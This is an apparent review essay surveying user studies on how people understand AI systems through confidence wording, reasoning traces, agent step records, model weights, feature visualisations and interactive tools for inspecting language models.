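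That can't explain why they were so poor at telling good answers from bad ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, a person who can't tell them apart will be more confident in the correct answer half the time. Participants were more confident in the correct answer 59 to 60 per cent of the time, while the models' own probabilities were higher for it 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that did not reach the reader.

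The second experiment compared long explanations, typically between 64 and 115 words depending on the model, with short ones and with answers accompanied only by a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none.

The wording "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it, so a chatbot could help its readers by matching its wording to its probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the probabilities. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

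This remedy depends on how well the model can judge itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well newer models predict whether they will succeed at a task. Most predicted better than chance, but all were overconfident, and several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

### Reading the model's reasoning

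Many chatbots now display a chain of reasoning before or beside the answer. The model generates this text word by word, as it does any other text, but readers can easily mistake it for a record of how the model reached its answer. The computation takes place in the activations, and the text may not describe it accurately, so the reason given for an answer could differ from the one that produced it.

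One way to test whether a printed step mattered is to change it and see what happens to the text that follows. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) intervened on individual steps in this way and concluded that people misunderstand how the reasoning fits together.

The reasoning shown to users is sometimes not the text the model first produced. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the original reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was too long for people to read, so the researchers used a prompt to have it rewritten as three reasons supporting the final decision. The rewrite was in the first person and read as if the writer were still deliberating, although the decision had already been made. Revealing the reasoning increased trust.

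*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four user studies, each with a different kind of reasoning text. People rated the unedited reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1 the least interpretable, and found it more demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards. These ratings describe how the text felt to read, so they don't show which version taught people most about the model.

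People looking for mistakes in such reasoning also struggle with its length. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described the reasoning as repetitive and badly organised, and lost track when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier point. They often searched the web or relied on what they already knew, but a reader who knows little about the subject can only search.

### Following an agent's steps

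An agent's steps are easier to check than its reasoning, because many of them leave evidence, such as a page visited or an item in a shopping basket. But viewers can still misread what they see. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants watched closely, but many lost track of whether the agent was running, stuck or waiting for them. One mistook the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on a web page, for the agent's reasoning, and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

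A better display can make the record easier to consult. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done and how it had spent its time. They got 93 per cent right with the new display and 80 per cent with an existing one.

Noticing an error in a record is harder than finding a fact in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on noticing errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used an agent that lists its steps and takes screenshots as it browses. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

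The second experiment compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can look reasonable even if the agent misread a page at one step.

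In the third experiment, the researchers added the checklist to the full list of steps and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original list. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Original step list | New display |
|---|---|---|
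| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 233 | 221 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People using the new display took somewhat less time but caught no more errors, and those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. With so few participants, the data are compatible with a moderate gain or loss in accuracy, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from no change. The checklist may have contributed to that rise, because it showed a green tick when the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was wrong.

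Both groups of answers came with a list of steps, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse with the answer alone. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Watching while the agent works

Someone watching an agent live can stop it before it does harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Participants did some tasks themselves and supervised a browsing agent on others, with its written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other.

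People avoided ten of the 16 kinds of dark pattern more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes, for example, rose from 33 to 80 per cent. There was no difference for four kinds, and people did worse on the other two. But people reported noticing fewer dark patterns when supervising. They often avoided one without recognising it, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

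The agent's actions guided where participants looked. Several looked only at the product it had picked and missed manipulative claims about the others. Thirteen said they had to guess why it made its choices, and one assumed it had bought the cheapest item. They could not check these guesses from the display.

### Checking the finished work

Many people do not follow the steps at all and only look at the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions.

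Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were almost as confident as when they had fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had fixed the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though making the fix itself takes time.

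Seeing the agent fail did not make participants better at catching hidden errors overall. They fixed about 40 per cent of them whether the task with an obvious error came earlier or later. But the timing may have mattered. Participants fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when a task with an obvious error came immediately before, and in one of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. The second group is very small, but this is the pattern we would expect if people judge an agent by its most recent task.

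These experiments measured whether people noticed errors or avoided harm. They did not ask people to predict an agent's next action, so it remains unclear whether reading an agent's steps teaches people how it will behave on a new task.

There is also little evidence about lay users. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants all had some experience with agents or knew how they work. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) began with six people from Microsoft who had backgrounds in computer science, and *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested its display of a coding agent's steps with experts. People without this background would probably find fewer errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors, while the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

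## Showing the weights and units of a model

None of the displays described so far shows a model's parameters. If a model is small enough, its designers can print its parameters on the screen.

### A price model with its numbers showing

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how much showing people a model's weights helps them, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Anyone can understand what a coefficient such as the model's $350,000 per bathroom does, since each extra bathroom raises the predicted price by that amount.

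The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Two groups used a model based only on bathrooms and square footage, and two used a model based on eight features. For each model, one group saw the coefficients and the other saw only the predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models made the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the four groups with a model therefore came from the display.

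After 10 practice apartments, participants judged 12 new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. This let the researchers measure three skills separately.

Of the four groups, people who saw two coefficients were the best at predicting the model's output, and people who saw eight were the worst.

The model predicted the prices of the ten ordinary apartments more accurately than the participants did, so it made sense to follow it closely. But people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without them. All the groups with a model estimated prices better than the group without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

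The last two apartments had one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model did not account for this odd combination and priced both far too high. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. Later experiments varied the procedure to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on the three-bathroom estimate |
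|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Closer to the model's mistake |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one-tenth as high | Closer to the model's mistake |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction; half received a warning about odd apartments | Closer to the mistake without the warning; no significant difference with it |

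Visible coefficients can help people predict the model's output because they provide the formula, but to catch the model's mistake, people have to notice that the apartment is strange. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment. They also suspected that people in the first two experiments were influenced by their own guesses of the model's prediction, which were still on the screen when they estimated the price. The fourth experiment did not include these guesses and the harm remained, so the guesses cannot fully explain it.

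The warning's effect is consistent with overload but does not prove it. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two coefficients are not much to take in. The warning also asked people to take the odd layout into account, which could have helped even if overload was not the cause.

Another possibility is that people adopted the model's rule as their own. In a pilot study, people who saw the two coefficients estimated prices close to the model's before they saw its prediction. Someone who has accepted that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may not think a three-bathroom apartment is overpriced. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing any coefficients, which would have protected them from that mistake under either explanation.

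### From a weight to a picture of a unit

A neural network has too many parameters to read one by one, and most of them mean nothing on their own. GoogLeNet, an older network that recognises objects in photographs, has 6.8 million. Suppose a weight of 0.03 connects unit A to unit B in the next layer. When A's activation rises, B's tends to rise slightly. A reader can't relate this to photographs without knowing what A and B respond to.

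Researchers therefore often show what activates a unit instead of its weights. They can pick out the photographs in a large collection that activate it most strongly, or they can create an image that does so. The second method is called feature visualisation. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit, and adjusts every pixel to increase the activation. It repeats this step many times:

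x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, a is the unit's activation, and η sets the size of the step. The derivative ∂a/∂x is the rate at which the activation changes as the pixel gets brighter.

Take a unit connected to two neighbouring pixels, with brightness p on the left and q on the right, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its activation is a = 2p − 3q. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is −0.5. With η = 0.1, the first step changes p to 0.7 and q to 0.2, which raises the activation to 0.8. After a few more steps, the left pixel is white and the right one is black. A viewer could correctly conclude that the unit responds to an edge with the bright side on the left.

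But a unit with a = 5p − q would produce the same picture, because the picture shows only what activates a unit most. The two units behave differently on other images. For example, if both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is −1 and the second's is 4.

Deeper in the network, a unit's activation depends on all the layers before it, and the basic procedure tends to produce noisy images. Researchers add constraints that make the images look more natural, such as shifting and rotating them slightly during the search. The resulting images are easier to interpret, but the constraints may affect how faithfully the images show what activates the unit.

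### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether example images help people predict a unit's activation. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it very little. These were either synthetic images made by feature visualisation or ordinary photographs. Participants were then asked which of two new photographs would strongly activate the unit.

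In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between those who knew about this kind of network and those who did not. A study this small could miss a modest difference, but it shows that people can do the task well without training in machine learning.

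A person can do well on this task without knowing exactly what the unit responds to. If all nine examples show dogs on grass, they can pick the new photograph of a dog on grass without knowing whether the unit responds to the fur, the snout or the grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore used a different task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose which copy would activate the unit more. The instructions avoided technical terms and asked which image a machine would "favour".

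People were right 60 per cent of the time without examples and about 67 per cent with them, whether the examples were synthetic images, photographs or a mixture. Always choosing the copy of the photograph that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent. The examples therefore taught people only a little about which part of the photograph mattered. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of expertise was not the main problem.

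### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that scale alone did not make units clearer, even though larger networks have more units to divide the work among. They again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time comparing nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

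People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs, which helped more than synthetic images for all nine networks. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the smallest.

These scores came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs had the most extreme activations in the collection. The researchers repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs. When the strongly activating photograph was at about the 99th percentile instead of the very top, scores fell sharply with photographs as examples and almost to chance with synthetic images. People had learned to recognise the extreme cases but were much worse at predicting the unit's activation on slightly more ordinary photographs.

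The scores may also have been too high because people could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which showed almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one network and 53.6 per cent for another, when guessing should have been right half the time. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83 per cent with the first network and 80 per cent with the second, so allowing for the different baselines reverses the networks' order. Elimination does not explain why photographs help more than synthetic images, though, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they left out the weakly activating examples.

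Colin and colleagues designed two tests that people could not pass by elimination. They also switched from testing individual units to testing features found by a sparse autoencoder, since one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with heat maps showing where. In one test, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

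The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about six networks. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. A network trained in the usual way, on labelled photographs, scored 86. Four newer networks of about the same size, trained by other methods for a wide range of uses, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of the newer networks' features also matched the photographs less well and were less consistent with one another. The correct locations came from a saliency method, which may be wrong, but a different method gave broadly the same ranking.

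People's confidence did not predict these scores well. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the newer networks, but it came last in the clicking test and their descriptions of its features agreed least. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students rated whether each feature was interpretable as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and a student could answer "yes" after misinterpreting the feature.

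Automatic measures would be cheaper than asking people, but they give inconsistent results about which features are interpretable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several established measures with a new one, in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts its activations from the description. The established measures did not correlate with one another or with the new one.

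It is also unclear what makes a feature easy to understand. In Colin and colleagues' study, networks whose features were active in small areas scored better, but the comparison covered only six networks. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship like this among the individual units in their 2023 data.

Each of these tests covers one unit or feature at a time, and GoogLeNet alone has about seven thousand units. None of the studies asked people to predict how a network would classify a photograph. People can learn something about a network without getting much better at predicting its output. The saliency maps of cats and horses, for example, changed what people noticed much more than how well they predicted.

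### Learning from a small network

TensorFlow Playground and CNN Explainer are web tools that teach newcomers how neural networks work. In TensorFlow Playground, a person trains a small network on simple data and watches its activations, error and decision boundary change. The decision boundary is the line where the network's prediction switches from one category to the other.

Suppose the data are blue dots surrounded by a ring of orange ones. If the inputs are only the two coordinates of each dot and there is no layer between input and output, the network can draw only a straight line, so it cannot separate the colours. Adding a layer of three units lets it combine three lines into a rough triangle around the blue dots. The user can try both designs and see why the extra layer matters.

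CNN Explainer shows how a trained network recognises an image. Users start with an overview and then open individual steps, such as a convolution, in which the same small set of weights moves across the image and produces a number at each position. If the weights were 2 and −3, as in the two-pixel example, the highest numbers would mark places where a bright pixel has a dark one to its right. The network is fixed and already trained, so users cannot watch it learn.

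In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared both tools with four others, including Transformer Explainer for language models, and with their own tool, NeuroViz, which animates each change to the weights during training. Thirty-one graduate students in computer science and data science, all of whom had studied neural networks, explored each tool freely for five to seven minutes and then filled in a questionnaire.

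On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, NeuroViz averaged 81, TensorFlow Playground 78 and CNN Explainer 65. The difference between the first two was not significant. Students also rated the effort each tool required, their trust in it and how much it had improved their understanding. Of the 26 who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed their view of how transparent neural networks are.

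The students took no test before or after using the tools, so the study cannot show whether they learned anything. It also provides little evidence about newcomers. One student remarked that a newcomer would not necessarily understand what was going on in NeuroViz.

### Knowing networks and knowing one network

Even if these tools teach well, they mostly teach how networks work in general. Knowing what a particular trained network does is different and needs its own test. One could test general knowledge by asking whether an extra layer would help a network separate the blue dots from the orange ring, and knowledge of a particular network by asking which of two drawings it would classify as a sheep.

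TensorFlow Playground may teach someone that a network can rely on any pattern that was useful in training, but not whether their bank's network relies on postcodes. Similarly, someone can know the Q-learning rule without knowing what is in the corridor robot's table.

General knowledge can still help people avoid mistakes about a particular system. A viewer who knew how a Q-table works would not think the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants. But people who have seen every weight of a tiny network might overestimate how much anyone knows about a large one. The ratings in the *NeuroViz* study cannot show whether this happened.

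In *Visualising the Training Process of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Experts*, Peters, Kempen and colleagues (2019) tried to show how a network learns and what it has learned. They trained a network to recognise sketches of ten kinds of object. After each pass through the training data, their program placed a set of new sketches on a flat map, putting those that produced similar activations close together. Colours showed how the network classified each sketch, and the maps from successive passes formed a video.

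In one video, the sheep ended up far from the clouds and near bears standing on all fours, even though a sketched sheep can look much like a cloud. The researchers suspected that the network relied on legs. Viewers could test this by drawing a sheep without legs and checking whether it moved towards the clouds.

The video could also mislead people. Late in training, the groups on the map kept moving apart although the network was no longer getting better at recognising new sketches. A viewer who watched only the map might think the network was still improving, but a graph of its accuracy beside the map showed that it was not. Peters and colleagues evaluated the videos by inspecting them themselves, so it is unknown whether non-experts would notice the graph.

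## Showing the inside of a language model

Like an image network, a language model has too many weights to read one by one. But the last step of each calculation turns activations into a choice of word, and researchers can use that step to translate intermediate activations into words too. PatchLens, the browser tool for newcomers, uses this idea.

### From a sentence to the next word

A language model first splits its input into tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose weights are public, splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is the model's state at that point. When a layer revises a state, it can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

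After the last layer, the model uses the state at the end of the text to give every token in its vocabulary a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. For example, after the text "The Colosseum is in the city of", a model might give Rome a score of 4, Paris 2 and Athens 1, with much lower scores for all other tokens. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Raising T to 2 lowers Rome to 63 per cent, and reducing it to 0.5 raises Rome to 98 per cent. Temperature only changes how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens, although people often describe it as a control for creativity.

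The model writes a reply one token at a time. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. In each run it also predicts what follows every earlier token, although a chatbot never displays these predictions. The philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' first workshop found this confusing, probably because they were used to seeing one finished answer per question.

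### Reading a state and moving it

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to a state from an earlier layer, to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the model scored Rome by doubling the first and Paris by doubling the second. If the state halfway through were (1, 2), Rome would score 2 and Paris 4, so the lens would display Paris. If the later layers changed the state to (3, 1), the scores would be 6 and 2, and the model would answer Rome.

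If a PatchLens user types "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and clicks on the state at "Tower" in layer 20, they see a ranked list with France first and Paris third. The state evidently contains some information about the tower's location.

Such readings can be hard to generalise from. One student in the workshop wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, and typed a list that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, ending with "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". The result is suggestive, but the student did not know how to draw a conclusion about the model from one prompt.

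Reading a state also cannot show whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by changing the state, and takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and outputs "Paris", and the program saves its states. In the second, the model processes the sentence about the Colosseum and outputs "Rome". The third run repeats the second, but the program replaces the state at one layer and one token with the corresponding state from the first run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

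PatchLens users do this by dragging the state at "Tower" in layer 20 onto "um", the last token of "Colosseum", in the same layer. The model then answers "Paris". Only the copied state differed between the second and third runs, so it must have caused the change. Users could not learn this from the model's replies alone, because editing a prompt doesn't let them change one state on its own in the middle of the calculation.

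The conclusion applies only to that state and that pair of sentences. The model may also store the same information elsewhere, and another pair of landmarks may depend on a different layer, so researchers repeat the test across layers, tokens and many pairs of sentences. A novice who runs the test once and still gets Rome can't easily tell whether the information was somewhere else, the sentences were badly chosen or the tool was broken. Choosing sentences is also hard, because the model has to continue each one with a single predictable token, and an extra space at the end can change its prediction.

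### Learning the architecture

Both techniques concern particular predictions, whereas most teaching material explains the transformer, the architecture that language models share. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that runs GPT-2, a small and old language model, in the user's browser. Coloured bands trace the tokens through the model, and users can open each part to see its calculations. They can also type their own text and change the temperature with a slider. A 20-step guide explains what to look at.

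The researchers recruited people online who wanted to learn how text-generating AI works and rated their own familiarity with it as low. They randomly assigned each participant to the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video series, after cutting the blog post and videos down to the same topics. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study their material and then answered seven multiple-choice questions without it.

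The 30 people who used the tool answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly, significantly more than either the blog group or the video group (p = 0.021 for both). They did better than the video group on the model's overall structure, and better than the blog group on how temperature and similar settings affect the output. The video group rated its own understanding about as highly as the tool group did, but scored no better than the blog group. One viewer who had rated their understanding 4 out of 5 admitted to not remembering the details once the quiz began.

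This is reasonable evidence that the tool teaches beginners more in one sitting than the other two formats, but it should be read with caution. The researchers tested only for an advantage of the tool, which makes a given difference easier to call significant. They also dropped 38 of the 128 people who started, for failing simple questions about their material, hardly using it or rushing the quiz. If the three kinds of material lost different kinds of people, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable. Finally, 30 per cent of participants had a background in computer science or information technology, so some may have found the diagrams easier than most lay people would.

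The study also can't show which feature of the tool helped. Cho and colleagues point out that users did comparatively badly on the one topic without its own interactive display, which fits their view that interaction caused the gains, but that topic may have been harder. The quiz tested knowledge of transformers in general, not of why GPT-2 continued a particular sentence as it did.

### An architecture lesson against patching

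Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. An earlier study had suggested that language models are especially hard to explain through interactive web pages, and the researchers hoped that readable internal states might help. They recruited people with no formal background in AI through the same website as Cho and colleagues, and analysed results from 61 of them, 32 who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions, including one that tested whether they knew that a model's explanation of its previous answer is only more predicted text.

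PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The difference of −1.22 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data well.

| Analysis | PatchLens minus Transformer Explainer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 questions, 61 people | −1.22 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without a question that depended on the word "weights" | −0.91 | −2.36 to 0.54 |
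| Adjusted for two differences between the groups at the start | −1.28 | −3.07 to 0.51 |
| With six excluded people put back | −0.54 | −2.08 to 0.99 |

All the estimates favour Transformer Explainer, but all the intervals include zero. The data therefore do not establish that either tool taught more.

The results don't establish that the tools taught equally well either. To claim that, the researchers would have had to decide how large a difference could be without mattering. If they had chosen one question, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and 1, but it extends to −2.78, more than a fifth of the test. The study was also too small to detect a modest difference reliably. It had an 80 per cent chance of finding a true difference of 2.20 questions, and a lower chance of finding a smaller one. The main analysis does make it unlikely that PatchLens taught more by over a third of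 a question.

The two groups rated their own ability to explain the material almost the same, at 3.45 out of 5 with PatchLens and 3.30 with Transformer Explainer, but accuracy was 57 per cent with PatchLens and 67 per cent with Transformer Explainer. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. The ratings were therefore of some use for comparing people who had used the same tool, but not for comparing the tools, since they put PatchLens slightly ahead.

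The clearest difference was in how people used the tools. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Most Transformer Explainer users kept the sentence already on the screen or added words to it. PatchLens users often borrowed the form of an example and changed its content. To show that the model has only the text it is given, the PatchLens tutorial includes a prompt that begins with the user claiming to have told the model a favourite colour earlier. One person tried this with a favourite pet and with their mother's name. Others made up their own arithmetic patterns for the model to continue.

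PatchLens displays nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that users try their own, so the prompt counts reflect the two designs more than the people using them. The counts are also a poor measure of learning, since the group that wrote far more prompts did not score higher.

PatchLens users rated their tool less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users rated theirs, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble finding or operating the controls, and one spent a long time dragging states without being sure it had worked. Transformer Explainer users were more likely to complain about technical terms or assumed knowledge, and 45 per cent did.

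The questions had to be fair to both groups, so they covered only what both tools could teach. They left out what a logit lens reading means and what one can conclude when a patched state changes the answer. The study therefore shows that people without AI training can use these techniques on a large model, but not whether doing so helps them understand a particular prediction.

### Forecasting a chatbot's personality

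People who design their own chatbot have a more practical reason to look inside it. They usually write a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, but cannot be sure what personality will result. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a display that forecasts the chatbot's traits from its activations before anyone has talked to it.

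For each trait, such as empathy, the researchers had a language model write pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. A second, smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then answered the same questions under both, for example how to support a friend who has just lost a job. The researchers averaged its activations over the compassionate answers and over the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, b, is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to empathy. The program scores a new system prompt by how far the state a at its last token lies in that direction:

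s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Suppose again that a state has two numbers. If the compassionate answers average (5, 4) and the detached ones (1, 1), then b is (4, 3), which has length 5. A system prompt with the state (3, 1) scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 3. The program divides this by the highest score it got from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. If that highest score was 6, the display shows empathy at 0.5.

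In the study, 80 people recruited online in the United States each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before seeing any display, they rated where they expected the chatbot to fall between eight pairs of opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest. Then 42 of them saw the forecast as a circular chart, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with the chatbot for ten minutes and revise their prompt.

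On average, people's expectations differed significantly from the program's scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. Karny and colleagues conclude that users cannot reliably anticipate how their chatbots will behave.

The results do not support such a broad conclusion, because the researchers compared people's expectations with the tool's own scores and not with what the chatbots wrote. The two scales also use different units. An expected empathy of 8 out of 10 became 0.6 after conversion, while a score of 0.6 from the tool means 60 per cent of the way to the most extreme prompt, which may not be the same amount of empathy. People's ratings did correlate with the scores for all 15 traits, so those who expected a warmer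 chatbot had generally written a prompt that the tool also scored as warmer.

To check the scores, the researchers had a language model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The levels accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34 per cent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. For some traits, a difference between a person's judgement and the program's score may therefore have come from an error in the score.

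After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who had not (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042). This was the only significant difference in ten comparisons of the groups' questionnaire answers. People who saw the chart had also been slightly, though not significantly, more trusting before the chat, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence that the chart increased trust is therefore weak.

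The study found no evidence that the chart helped people anticipate behaviour. After chatting, the two groups were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. But the researchers did not ask them to predict anything after they had seen the chart, so people could have improved without the study detecting it.

The chart also had little visible effect on what people made. People with and without the chart wrote about 1.6 versions of their prompt on average and got similar scores on every trait. Those who saw it still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to have it again. Karny and colleagues suggest that an emotional-support chatbot may have been too easy a task to need the forecast. Someone trying to write a prompt for a harsh but honest critic might have found it more useful.

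### Using a chatbot after a lesson

People who learn how a language model produces text might use chatbots more carefully. None of the three studies of displays tested this, but two studies in schools tested it with lessons on how the models work.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One described ChatGPT in general terms. The other also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token from statistical patterns, listed its limitations with examples of its errors, and gave tips for using it. The 36 pupils in the analysis then solved eight mathematical puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong half the time, and either accepted it or picked from four other answers.

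| Share of ChatGPT's answers that pupils accepted (%) | General text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Correct answers | 80.9 | 63.2 |

The drop in accepting correct answers was significant (p = 0.025), but the drop in accepting wrong ones was not. Across both rows, pupils made the right choice 62.5 per cent of the time after the general text and 57.2 per cent after the longer one. The longer text seems to have made its readers more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong. They still felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

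The study had so few pupils that its published averages and spreads are compatible with either a fall of about 27 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong answers or a rise of about 13. Pupils also spent only about four minutes on the longer text. Finding the error in a particular geometry puzzle takes mathematics, and knowing that ChatGPT predicts tokens doesn't help with that.

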